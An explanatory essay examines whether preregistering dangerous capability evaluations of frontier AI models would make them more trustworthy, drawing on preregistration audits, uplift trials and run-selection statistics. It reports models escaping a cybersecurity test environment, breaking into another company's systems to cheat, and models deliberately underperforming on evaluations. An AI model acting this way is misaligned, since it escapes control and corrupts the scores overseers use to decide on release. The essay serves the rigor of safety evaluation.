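# Would preregistered dangerous capability evaluations resist the failures preregistration shows in science?

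## What preregistration is, and what dangerous capability evaluations decide

Preregistration means filing a dated document that fixes a study's questions, methods and analysis before any results exist. Researchers in psychology, economics and medicine use it to keep themselves from adjusting a study after seeing how it is turning out. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause large-scale harm, such as making a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests on their most advanced models, known as frontier models, and use the results to decide whether to train a model further, release it or add safeguards first.

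Preregistering a plan would probably do little by itself to make those tests more trustworthy. In science, preregistration has often failed because researchers write vague plans and depart from them without saying so. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) found no fewer positive results in preregistered psychology studies than in related studies without a plan. Plans that outside reviewers approve before the results exist have a better record. Preregistered evaluations would need that kind of review and a log of every test run, though neither would fix a bad test.

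### What a preregistration contains

A preregistration for a laboratory experiment typically sets out the hypotheses, the groups to compare, the controls, the sample size and the method of randomising and blinding, according to *A call for preregistration of in vitro research*. It should also specify which measurement is the main outcome, which statistical test the researchers will use, and on what grounds they will exclude data. Data Colada, a blog by the makers of the registration site AsPredicted, advises authors to specify exactly how they will run the key analyses, and to include only details whose absence would make a reader suspicious.

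Researchers file the document with a registry, which timestamps it. Medical researchers use ClinicalTrials.gov, and psychologists mostly use AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework. Vaccaro (2026) reports in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that ClinicalTrials.gov has over half a million entries and the Open Science Framework has over 100,000.

The date matters because every study involves choices in collecting, scoring and analysing data that can change the result. Methodologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. P-hacking means exploiting them by trying one analysis after another, or collecting more data, until a result is statistically significant. By convention, that means chance alone would produce a result so strong less than 5 percent of the time. HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known, means finding a pattern in the data and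 presenting it as the prediction the study set out to test. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* points out that this can be an honest mistake, because hindsight makes results look predictable. Outcome switching means reporting a different main outcome from the one registered. Some studies are never published, because researchers don't submit disappointing results or because journals reject them.

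Readers can compare a paper with its dated plan. Any difference between the registered plan and what the researchers did or reported is a deviation, and it is undisclosed if the paper does not mention it. Many deviations are sensible, for example when equipment breaks or volunteers fail to turn up. Undisclosed deviations are the problem, and *Big little lies*, a compendium of p-hacking strategies, adds that some researchers write the "plan" after the study is over.

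### Registered reports

A registered report is a paper that a journal agrees to publish, based on reviewers' judgment of its plan, before anyone knows the results. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes the process. Researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan. In Stage 1 review, referees criticise the design while the researchers can still change it. If the plan passes, the journal commits to publishing the paper whether or not the hypotheses hold up, provided the researchers follow the plan. The researchers then collect their data and submit the full paper, which referees check against the plan in Stage 2. Nobody may reopen the argument about methods at this stage, and the editors may not reject the paper because they dislike the findings. The researchers can add unplanned analyses if they label them.

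Two psychology journals proposed the format in 2012, although a parapsychology journal had used a similar one from 1976 to 1992. More than 300 journals now use it, according to the Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* page.

The promise of publication removes much of the motive for p-hacking, because a null result no longer keeps the author from publishing. The editors also have some power to enforce the plan. Nosek and Lakens (2014), in *Registered Reports*, introduced a journal issue made up entirely of preregistered replications. In two cases the authors came back with samples far smaller than they had registered, and the editors made them collect more data before accepting the papers. A registry stores the plan but has no power to enforce it, and nobody has to read it.

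### From a threat to a decision

An evaluation of a frontier model starts with threat modelling. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide to practice among the large developers, describes this as developers and outside specialists working out how a harm might come about and where the people attempting it would get stuck. For a biological weapon, the specialists might decide that novices fail mainly at the laboratory bench. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, points out that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint on a particular actor. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment does not remove the need to obtain centrifuges.

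The evaluators then choose tasks to stand in for the threat, since nobody can safely test the threat itself. Automatically marked question sets take the fewest resources. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology questions than a model already judged safe, evaluators may stop there. Otherwise, they can test for particular bottlenecks, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work, or simulate a large part of the attack from end to end.

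Every stand-in raises the problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. A good score on written virology questions may reveal little about whether a beginner could keep cells alive. Cheating can also make scores misleading. CSIS recounts an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026, in which models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. Their scores no longer measured performance on the assigned tasks, though the break-in was itself a fair demonstration of cyber capability.

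The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators use prompting, tools, training and repeated attempts to bring out a model's full ability. A model may refuse a question that it could answer, or fail with one prompt and succeed with another. Its score is therefore a lower bound on its ability. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results this way and keeping a safety margin.

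The evaluators compare the score with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards, delay or stop. Developers publish their thresholds, tests and responses in a policy called a frontier safety framework. A typical threshold is described in words, for example that a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy a biological weapon, so somebody has to decide which score counts as significant help. If the model is found to be below the threshold, the finding is called a rule-out result, and the developer can continue development or release the model without the extra safeguards.

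That finding can affect whether a model is trained or deployed. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early statement of the approach, recommends that developers avoid training models that fail such tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes many proposals in which evaluation results would determine whether development or deployment may continue. The same review cites the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that cannot do a dangerous task is probably safe in that respect, while a model that can do it is not necessarily dangerous. The first half of that argument holds only if the evaluators tried hard enough to get the model to do the task. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

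### Human uplift studies

The most direct evidence comes from human uplift studies, which compare people working with a model to people working without one. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express the result as a ratio, *U*, which is performance with the model divided by performance with ordinary tools such as web search. A *U* of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a *U* of 5 means people do five times as well with it.

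*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that used safe materials to imitate the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All had the internet, and about half also had the leading AI models of the time, without their safety classifiers. The team registered its plan beforehand, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent).

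That is a weak rule-out result. The team had designed the trial around expected success rates of 40.4 and 18.8 percent. With only nine successes in all, the 95 percent confidence interval for *U* ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based tasks and models of much the same generation, and found them 4.16 times more accurate with the models than with the internet alone. Both findings can be true, since answering questions about biology and doing it are different skills, but an evaluator who picked the tasks after seeing both sets of results could have reported either. Smaller design details also matter. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*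 (2025), a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an expert briefly advised participants who got stuck before they made a second attempt. Hong and colleagues gave their novices no such help.

### The reversed incentive

Preregistration developed among researchers who gain from positive findings. Chambers and Tzavella write that scientists are trained to follow the evidence like detectives, but journals and employers reward them for winning the case like lawyers. The abuses that preregistration targets mostly bias results toward effects that do not exist.

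A developer testing its own model usually gains from a rule-out result, because evidence of danger can mean delay, expensive safeguards or no release at all. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers scope their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch, when they should be trying to find as many failures as possible. The incentive to rule out danger doesn't prove that any developer has acted on it, but it means that careless work can help the developer. A small sample and clumsy measures usually hurt a psychologist's case, because weak studies miss real effects. An evaluator who uses ten volunteers and a lazy prompt can miss a dangerous capability for the same reason, which gives the developer the result it wants without anyone cheating.

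Small samples are common. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier uplift studies had 8 to 10 participants. Even 30 people per group is too few to reliably detect a moderate effect (0.4 standard deviations). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) puts the chance of detecting one at under 20 percent. The chance is actually about one in three with the standard two-sided test, but most such trials would still miss the effect.

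Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They ask for at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety. They do not accept "no significant difference" as evidence of safety and instead recommend an equivalence test, in which the evaluators set a limit in advance and must then show that the true effect lies within it. A small sample then counts against the developer, because its wide margin of error will not fit within the limit. The result depends heavily on the limit chosen. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example, and the trial by Hong and colleagues rules out an effect of that size on its tasks, but not a twofold one.

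The incentive is not always the same. An academic group studying uplift probably still has more to publish if it finds some, and a developer that has already installed the safeguards loses little from a positive finding. The model can also be the source of a low score. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites demonstrations of models deliberately underperforming on their own, though observers often think of this as something a developer would arrange to please an outside tester. Preregistration does not constrain this behavior, because it binds only the evaluators.

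### What an evaluator can change after seeing the scores

Vaccaro lists about thirty choices in behavioural experiments on AI models that researchers can adjust to get the result they want. Most of them also apply to dangerous capability evaluations, where the temptation is to lower the score.

| Choice | How a late change can produce a rule-out result |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The evaluator drops tasks that the model solved, calling them faulty or unrealistic. |
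| Attempts per task | The evaluator counts only the first attempt. A model with a 10 percent chance on each independent try has a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten. |
| Elicitation | The evaluator stops improving prompts and tools once the score is comfortably low. |
| Refusals | The evaluator counts a refusal as inability. |
| Model version | The evaluator reports a weaker version than the one that the developer will release. |
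| Scoring rule | The evaluator demands a complete solution where a partial one would already help an attacker. |
| Threshold | The evaluator raises the score that counts as dangerous, or rereads a verbal threshold more generously. |

Any of these changes may have a good reason. Hong and colleagues cut the virus yield that counted as success to a fifth of its original level because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They also replaced the registered statistical test with one better suited to few successes. They disclosed both changes and made them before learning which group each participant was in. Without dated documents, an outsider could not have distinguished these changes from ones made to get a preferred result.

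Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how much such choices can change a finding. The simulation tested whether AI models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate toward a number seen earlier. Varying the model, the prompt, the questions and a few other settings gave 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment. Some showed anchoring well above the human range, some showed none, and some showed the reverse.

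Running another version of such an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, and an abandoned run leaves no trace in the published paper. Uplift trials with human volunteers are slow and expensive enough to discourage this, so automated tests are the most vulnerable to selective reporting. An evaluator could run one forty times and report a single run. A run log, meaning a record of every time evaluators ran a test on a model, including unreported runs, would reveal the other thirty-nine. Preregistration would miss them if the evaluator explored first and then registered the version that gave the convenient answer. Vaccaro's proposed template asks researchers to disclose their pilot runs, but readers must still trust the evaluator about runs that nobody else saw.

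## What a fixed plan can guarantee in theory

A fixed plan stops an evaluator from choosing the most convenient of several results. Simple probability is enough to calculate how much this helps and how much risk remains when the evaluator follows the plan exactly.

### How trying many analyses produces false findings

A false positive is a result that looks like a real effect but came from chance. Researchers cap its probability at an error rate, α, which most fields set at 5 percent. The cap applies to a single analysis. Suppose a researcher runs *k* analyses where there is nothing to find, and that the analyses are independent, so that knowing one outcome does not help anyone predict the others. Each analysis avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α. All of them avoid it with probability (1 − α)^*k*, so the chance of at least one false positive is

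1 − (1 − α)^*k*

With α = 0.05 and *k* = 10, this comes to 0.40. A researcher who tries ten analyses and reports only the best one has a 40 percent chance of announcing an effect that does not exist, while still stating the error rate as 5 percent. With twenty analyses the chance is 64 percent.

Analyses of the same data usually overlap, which tends to lower the chance of at least one false positive. If all ten analyses always gave the same answer, the chance would stay at 5 percent. It cannot exceed *k* times α, however the analyses overlap, so a researcher can keep the overall error rate at or below 5 percent by dividing α by *k*, the number of analyses. Readers can check that correction only if they know how many analyses the researcher ran.

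A preregistration can show readers how many tests a researcher planned. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, describes a researcher who registers three tests and reports only the one that reached significance. Someone who read only the researcher's paper would put the error rate at 5 percent, but a reader who also has the plan can count three tests and put it at 14 percent.

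The problem can arise even when the researcher runs only one analysis. Many researchers compare two groups with Student's *t*-test, but switch to Welch's *t*-test if the data in the two groups are unequally spread. Across many repetitions of the study, such a researcher would use both tests, so the overall error rate depends on both. Methodologists call these data-dependent choices forking paths. They can occur when the researcher isn't trying to get a particular result, and each choice may be sensible.

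### The same arithmetic when the evaluator wants a low score

In a dangerous capability evaluation, the costly mistake is to clear a model that is above the threshold. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 20 percent of tasks solved, and the model's true success rate is 22 percent. The test has 100 tasks. If each task is an independent trial with a 22 percent chance of success, the probability that the model solves *s* tasks or fewer is the binomial sum

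Σ C(100, *i*) × 0.22^*i* × 0.78^(100 − *i*), for *i* from 0 to *s*

A score below 20 percent, meaning 19 tasks or fewer, clears the model. A single honest run has a 27.8 percent chance of clearing it. If the evaluator makes five independent runs and reports the lowest score, the chance rises to 1 − (1 − 0.278)^5, or 80.4 percent.

A stricter rule would require the upper 95 percent confidence bound to be below 20 percent. The bound is the highest true success rate that remains plausible given the score. The evaluator could then clear the model only if a model with a true success rate of 20 percent would score this low no more than 5 percent of the time.

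| Rule for clearing the model | Highest passing score | Chance of clearing it, one run | Chance of clearing it, lowest of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 20 percent | 19 | 27.8% | 80.4% |
| Upper bound below 20 percent, approximate formula | 14 | 3.0% | 14.3% |
| Upper bound below 20 percent, exact formula | 13 | 1.6% | 7.8% |

The two versions of the stricter rule differ because statisticians use several formulas for the bound. A model with a true rate of exactly 20 percent would solve 14 tasks or fewer 8.0 percent of the time, which is too often, and 13 or fewer 4.7 percent of the time, so the exact calculation requires a score of 13 or lower. A common textbook approximation puts the bound for a score of 14 at 19.7 percent, so the model passes. The plan should name the formula, because an evaluator who had just seen a score of 14 could otherwise choose the one that passes the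 model.

Registering a single run under the simple rule lowers the chance of a wrong clearance from 80 to 28 percent. The remaining 28 percent comes from the rule itself, so registering the rule earlier would not reduce it. The exact bound is a better rule, but with no limit on runs, an evaluator who makes twenty and reports the lowest result also has a 28 percent chance of wrongly clearing the model. The plan therefore has to fix a sound rule, and someone has to be able to count the runs.

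Repeated runs are useful if the evaluator reports all of them. Five runs on fresh tasks amount to one test with 500 tasks. Even under the simple rule, the pooled score would fall below 20 percent only about 13 percent of the time.

The stricter rule can fail to clear a model that is below the threshold. With 100 tasks, the exact bound would clear a model that truly solves 15 percent of tasks only 35 percent of the time. With 1,000 independent tasks, it would clear that model more than 99 percent of the time and would almost never clear the model at 22 percent.

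All these figures assume that results are independent, which may not be true in real evaluations. If the 100 tasks are 20 groups of five near-copies that the model solves or fails together, the test has only 20 independent results. The exact rule, if it still treats them as 100, would clear the model at 22 percent about 15 percent of the time instead of 1.6 percent. Dependence can have the opposite effect when an evaluator repeats the same tasks. A model that always solves the same 22 tasks and fails the other 78 will score 22 on every run, so the evaluator gains nothing by repeating the test. The 80 percent figure applies when each run draws new tasks, or when the model has the same 22 percent chance on every task each time. Most real tests probably fall between these extremes.

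### Does the date matter?

In *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, Nosek and colleagues (2019) argue that preregistration separates planned from unplanned research by reducing flexibility that researchers do not notice, which helps readers judge how uncertain a finding is. The idea is that an explanation written after seeing the data fits them by construction, so those data cannot refute it as they could a prediction. In an earlier paper, Nosek's group wrote that "standard tools of statistical inference assume prediction".

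Devezer and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, quote that line and reject it, arguing that an inference can be valid without preregistration. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, gives examples. Police who search a whole DNA database have not named a suspect in advance, but a match is still strong evidence because the test almost never matches the wrong person. By the formula above, if the chance of a false match were one in a billion, searching a million people would produce a false match only about 0.1 percent of the time. Mayo also recalls looking for the car that had dented a parked Camaro by searching for a tail fin that fitted the dent. The dent both suggested the hypothesis and confirmed it, but the conclusion was sound because hardly anything else could have left that shape.

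Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, still defends preregistration. In Mayo's account, a claim has passed a severe test if the test would very probably have gone against the claim had it been false. Trying many analyses and reporting the best makes a test less severe, and a dated plan lets others check whether that happened. The same reasoning applies to rule-out results. Under the exact rule with one run, a model at the 20 percent threshold would fail to get clearance about 95 percent of the time. If the evaluator reports the lowest of five runs, the model would fail only 79 percent of the time. The same reported score is therefore weaker evidence when it is the lowest of five.

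Many Bayesian statisticians measure evidence without regard to the sampling plan. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data, and its value is the same whether the researcher fixed the sample size in advance or kept collecting until the result looked good. Mayo replies that stopping when the result looks good still raises the chance of a wrong conclusion. The Bayesian argument doesn't justify hiding runs, because a Bayes factor for five runs has to include all five. One that includes only the lowest-scoring run is based on incomplete data.

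### Openness at publication as a substitute

*Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* (Rubin, 2020) reviews 17 proposed benefits of preregistration and concludes that open reporting at publication can serve the same purposes. Preregistration offers what Rubin calls historical transparency, which lets readers compare what the researchers did with what they had planned. Open reporting offers contemporary transparency, which lets readers compare what the researchers did with everything else they could have done. It requires reasons for each choice, public data, materials and code, and checks on whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable analyses. If a researcher planned test A but used test B, readers should care whether B was a good choice, and they can judge that without knowing about A.

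In Rubin's example, researchers test whether jelly beans cause acne, trying twenty colours and finding a link only for green. Anyone who opens the public data will see the results for the other nineteen. The researchers could delete those results, but that would be fraud, and Rubin points out that a fraudulent researcher can also write the "plan" after the study.

The argument is good for a study that can publish everything, but much weaker for dangerous capability evaluations. A developer can hardly publish its tasks on making biological weapons, and outsiders cannot rerun the analysis without access to the model. Deleting the data on nineteen jelly beans is plainly misconduct, but an evaluator who reruns an automated test and keeps the last score may think of the earlier runs as debugging, and public data from the reported run would not reveal them.

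Rubin also argues that hidden tests matter only when they bear on the researcher's claim. A woman who takes a pregnancy test and a drug test can report only the first without misleading anyone about whether she is pregnant. If she takes a hundred pregnancy tests and reports only the one positive result, she misleads people. Five runs of one evaluation are like the hundred pregnancy tests because they all address the same claim about the same model.

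Testing for more capabilities does not raise the chance of releasing a dangerous model if the model must pass every test. That chance grows only when the evaluator can choose which result counts. Suppose a developer tests for ten separate dangers, and each test has a 5 percent chance of clearing a model that has the danger it tests for. If the developer releases only models that pass all ten tests, a model with even one of the dangers gets through at most 5 percent of the time.

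### Whether researchers may change the plan

Rubin's 2025 paper argues that preregistration cannot guarantee an overall error rate if researchers may depart from the plan, as advocates often allow when they call it "a plan, not a prison". The formula for that rate needs a value for *k*. If researchers may change the analysis whenever a sample presents an unforeseen problem, *k* includes every analysis they would have switched to in every sample they might have drawn. Nobody can count those, so nobody can calculate the error rate. Rubin applies this even to a study in which the researchers kept to the plan, because they would have changed the analysis with other data. Audits show that researchers often depart from their plans, so the objection covers most preregistered work.

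Lakens (2024), in *When and how to deviate from a preregistration*, defends some departures from the plan. The plan may have left out information, the data may violate an untested assumption, or a background belief behind the design may be false. The planned analysis can then give a wrong answer, and Lakens asks researchers to weigh a change's effect on the severity of the test against its effect on the validity of the conclusion. A justified and disclosed change can leave the study better than the plan would have. Other scientists can then ask which alternative analyses were defensible and whether they would have led to the same conclusion. Willroth and Atherton (2024), in *Best Laid Plans*, likewise hold that a preregistration keeps its value if researchers document and report their deviations, but they add that psychologists mostly leave deviations unreported or report them unsystematically.

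Rubin and Lakens agree that a plan nobody may change will be invalid for some samples, but that letting researchers change it makes its error rate unknown. Suppose the software that gives a model its tools crashes during 30 of the 100 tasks, and the plan counts an unfinished task as a failure. An evaluator who followed the plan would report a low score caused by the crashes, so the evaluator should clearly rerun the test. But evaluators look harder for faults when they dislike a result. If the evaluator in the earlier example finds a reason to rerun the test once whenever the score is 20 or more, the chance of clearing the model under the simple rule rises from 28 to 48 percent, and each rerun may have a plausible explanation.

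Rubin allows that a rigid plan suits quality control in a factory, where testers know which features of a test matter, how large a defect must be to matter, and what each kind of error costs. Automated capability tests come fairly close to this. Developers run similar tests on one model after another, and the threshold defines the defect. They can also code the whole analysis before the run, an idea Rubin credits to Lakens and DeBruine, which leaves no choices to make once the scores arrive. Trials with human volunteers are less like factory testing. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the original virus yield was not achievable, and a more rigid plan would not have changed that.

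Rubin's objection therefore applies more to loosely worded permission to deviate than to preregistration. A plan can list the faults that justify a rerun and have someone who has not seen the score decide whether one occurred. The evaluator then can no longer choose reruns based on their results, although unforeseen problems will still come up.

### Valid statistics after a departure

Economists, who call a preregistered statistical analysis a pre-analysis plan, have begun to work out what to do when researchers have already departed from one. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (Sarfati and Vilfort, 2025) considers a researcher who reports every planned result and then adds an unplanned one because of something in the data. The usual confidence interval for the added result is wrong even though the researcher hid nothing, because readers see that result only in samples that prompted the researcher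 to report it.

Their simplest example has two estimates, one planned and one unplanned, with a correlation of 0.5. Both true effects are zero. If the researcher reports the unplanned estimate only when the planned one is positive, the reported unplanned estimates will average about 0.4 standard errors above zero.

To correct for this, the researcher first writes the reason for departing as a condition on the data, such as "the planned effect was significant at the 5 percent level". Sarfati and Vilfort call the samples that meet the condition the deviation set, *D*. The researcher then works out how the unplanned estimate behaves within that set. It no longer follows the usual bell curve, because the condition cuts part of the curve away. Finally, the researcher calculates an interval that contains the true value β in 95 percent of the samples in the set:

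Pr(β is in the interval | the data are in *D*) = 0.95

The more strongly an unplanned estimate correlates with whatever prompted it, the larger the correction it needs. The correction is largest when the data only just met the condition for making the estimate. No correction is necessary if the reason for making the estimate was unrelated to its result. This includes honest oversights in the plan, a new statistical method, and changes the researcher made after a pilot study on separate people.

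Sarfati and Vilfort applied the method to a trial by Bessone and colleagues, who studied whether more sleep helped poor workers in Chennai. The plan was to estimate separate effects for two ways of improving night sleep and let each effect depend on whether workers also took daytime naps. After seeing the results, Bessone and colleagues pooled the night-sleep groups and estimated a single effect for naps. The ordinary 95 percent interval for that effect ran from 0.031 to 0.182, which is entirely above zero.

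The researchers had given several reasons for pooling. One was that people who got both naps and a night-sleep treatment did about as well as people who only napped. Conditioning on that reason left the interval unchanged, because the data easily met the condition. Another was that neither night-sleep treatment had a significant effect on its own, though one came close. Adding that condition gave an interval from −0.0001 to 0.184, which just includes zero. Setting the significance cutoff for the night-sleep treatments at 10 percent instead of 5 moved the lower end to −0.041, and setting it at 1 percent moved it back to 0.025. Whether the effect of naps was statistically significant therefore depended on which cutoff the researchers had in mind when they called the night-sleep effects not significant.

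This work answers part of Rubin's objection. Sarfati and Vilfort prove that a researcher does not always have to list every departure that some other sample might have prompted. It can be enough to describe the reason that applied to the actual data, provided the researcher would have given the same description for every sample it covers and the different reasons do not overlap. This makes the estimate less precise.

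They also prove that the method cannot protect readers from a researcher who misreports the reason. If researchers may describe their motives however they like, no useful procedure can guarantee correct coverage. This limits the method's use in AI evaluations, where the evaluator may strongly prefer one result. An evaluator who says "we reran the test because the server failed" is claiming that the reason was unrelated to the score and so no correction is needed. Outsiders would need the server's records to check this. Even a real failure may be related to the score, since a more capable model might use its tools more heavily and overload the server more often.

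Sarfati and Vilfort cite a survey in which 83 percent of experimental economists accepted departures from a plan if they were disclosed. That figure combines two answers from the survey, which Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*. A small majority of the 513 people who answered thought researchers could deviate as much as they wanted if they made clear where and why. The rest of the 83 percent wanted deviations to be sparing. Only a quarter of respondents thought a paper's appendix should compare the planned analyses with the published ones, which is about the easiest way for a reader to find undisclosed departures. Imai and colleagues warn that respondents may be keener on preregistration than experimental economists in general.

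Respondents also gave significant results an average credibility of 8.6 out of 10 when the tests were preregistered and 7.0 when they were not. They trust preregistered results more, even though they mostly accept the flexibility that, in Rubin's view, removes preregistration's statistical guarantee. Disclosure makes that position reasonable only if somebody checks the registered plan, and the median respondent guessed that reviewers look at it 31 percent of the time.

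### A good plan for a poor test

Everything so far assumes that the test is worth running. Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that the value of a statistical test depends entirely on how well the statistical model matches the theory behind it, so better statistics will not help if the match is poor. They also see little reason to expect writing a plan to lead researchers to better theories.

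*The value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020), a blog post, quotes Francis, who makes the point more sharply by asking what researchers without a predictive theory would preregister. They could write down guesses, or predictions from coin flips, and some would come true. The post also describes a preregistered study which predicted that exposure to inequality would change people's willingness to support a redistributive policy in public. The result went in the opposite direction and was consistent with noise, but the researchers still presented it as real-world evidence of an effect. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which uses behavioural research in policy, concedes in a reply to Szollosi's group that such work is only as good as the theories behind it.

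In a dangerous capability evaluation, the theory explains how harm would occur and why these tasks stand in for it. The 20 percent threshold in the worked example has no meaning without that explanation. A developer could register the tasks, the formula and a single run, follow the plan exactly, and learn only that the model solves few of those 100 tasks.

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed a numerical measure of a test's severity. As Rubin explains it, the measure divides the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true by the probability of the result on background knowledge alone. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model is safe, and that before the test the evaluators think a safe model and a dangerous one equally likely. With well-chosen tasks, a safe model might score low 95 percent of the time and a dangerous one 5 percent of the time. The overall probability of a low score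 is then 50 percent, and the ratio is 1.9. With badly chosen tasks, the dangerous model might also score low 90 percent of the time. The overall probability is then 92.5 percent and the ratio is 1.03, so the evaluators learn almost nothing from a low score.

Popper's measure of severity does not depend on when researchers chose the hypothesis or how many analyses they tried, so Rubin argues that preregistration does not make a test more severe in Popper's sense. Popper relied on other scientists to criticise the test. Stage 1 review can provide that criticism, but a registry does not.

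## Audits that compare preregistered plans with published papers

The calculations above assume that researchers write a precise plan and then follow it. Since 2019, several teams have checked both assumptions by comparing registered plans with the resulting papers. Many plans left important choices open, and in most papers the researchers departed from their plan somewhere, usually without disclosing it.

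An audit that counts only deviations makes vague plans look better than precise ones, because vagueness can hide departures. A researcher who registers "we will exclude outliers" can exclude almost anyone and still follow the plan, whereas readers can catch a changed cutoff if the plan said "we will exclude anyone more than three standard deviations from the mean."

### How much the plans left open

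Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, scored how firmly each plan settled 29 researcher degrees of freedom, such as when to stop collecting data or how to treat missing answers. For each one, a plan scored 0 if it left the choice open, 1 if it settled part of it, 2 if another researcher could have reproduced the procedure exactly, and 3 if it also ruled out every alternative. Two coders scored each plan separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

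One study scored 105 plans from the Open Science Framework. Researchers had written 53 of them in a format with almost no instructions and 52 on a structured form with 26 questions. The form came from a competition in which the Center for Open Science gave $1,000 prizes to researchers who completed it and later published their results. The Center checked that the answers were complete but did not judge the science.

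The median score was 0.57 without the form and 0.81 with it, and no plan scored above 1.47. The scale is strict, because a score of 3 usually needed an explicit promise that few researchers would think to write. But the plans still look loose if every score of 2 or more counts as a settled choice:

| Choice | Left open, no form | Left open, structured form | Settled, no form | Settled, structured form |
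|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 38% | 2% | 23% | 33% |
| Criteria for drawing conclusions, such as the significance level | 85% | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Missing data | 81% | 29% | 0% | 6% |
| Outliers | 85% | 58% | 9% | 23% |
| When to stop collecting data | 57% | 35% | 4% | 6% |
| Software and estimation method | 96% | 90% | 4% | 4% |

Most of the remaining plans partly settled the choice. The form made the most difference on topics where it had a specific question, such as missing data, and almost none where it had no question, such as software. Even with a specific question, most researchers went from writing nothing to writing part of an answer. Some of the improvement may also have occurred because the people who used the form were working toward a prize.

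The coders also counted the hypotheses in each plan, and the two counts matched only 14 percent of the time. If readers cannot tell how many hypotheses the researchers registered, they cannot correct the error rate for the number of tests or check whether the paper reports every hypothesis.

Ofosu and Posner found similar gaps in 195 pre-analysis plans that economists and political scientists registered between 2011 and 2016. They checked whether each plan clearly described its hypotheses, main outcome, treatment and statistical model. Only half of the plans clearly described all four, according to Heirene, LaPlante and colleagues (2024) in *Preregistration specificity and adherence*.

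In *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses*, Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada and colleagues (2025) drew a random sample of 100 from the 382 preregistered meta-analyses that psychology journals published in 2021. A meta-analysis pools the results of earlier studies. They checked each plan for 23 decisions, and the median plan covered 13. Nearly all the plans named the outcomes of interest, but only 63 named the statistical model, and only 18 explained what the researchers would do when one study supplied several results. Four gave the formula for calculating the size of an effect.

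Preregistered plans in brain-recording research can omit the most flexible part of the study, the analysis of the recordings. *Variability in Preprocessing and Analysis of the Error‐Related Negativity*, a review of research on one brain signal, found 22 studies that mentioned a preregistration or were registered reports, but only 13 of them had registered a plan for analysing the recordings. Researchers used 163 different combinations of the core data-cleaning steps across the 202 studies that the reviewers coded in detail. Specialists have since written a detailed template for such studies, which the Center for Open Science presents in *Introducing the EEG and ERP Methods Template*.

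Bakker and colleagues use a standard self-esteem questionnaire as an example of the problem. A researcher who registers only its name can still choose which questions to count and how to combine them. An evaluator who registers only the name of a question set has the same freedom over how to run and score it. The structured-form results suggest that a template would get evaluators to address such choices, but that many would give imprecise answers unless somebody sent the plan back for revision.

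### How often researchers departed from their plans

The best-documented audit is *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021). It covers every article that earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017, a total of 23 articles and 38 plans. Authors could earn the badge by declaring that they had a permanent public plan, and nobody reviewed the plans.

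Claesen and colleagues had to set aside 11 of the 38 plans. For four, they could not establish which document was the final plan, and seven lacked basic details such as a sample size or a statistical analysis. Two coders checked whether the remaining 27 studies followed their plans on the hypothesis, variables, sample size, rules for excluding data, procedure and analysis. They accepted disclosure of a deviation anywhere, including in footnotes and online supplements, and recorded no deviation if a vague plan was compatible with the paper.

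Two of the 27 studies followed the plan on all six points. In another, the authors departed from the plan but disclosed every deviation. The other 24 (89 percent) had at least one deviation that the authors did not fully disclose. In nine of those 24, the authors did not fully disclose any of their deviations.

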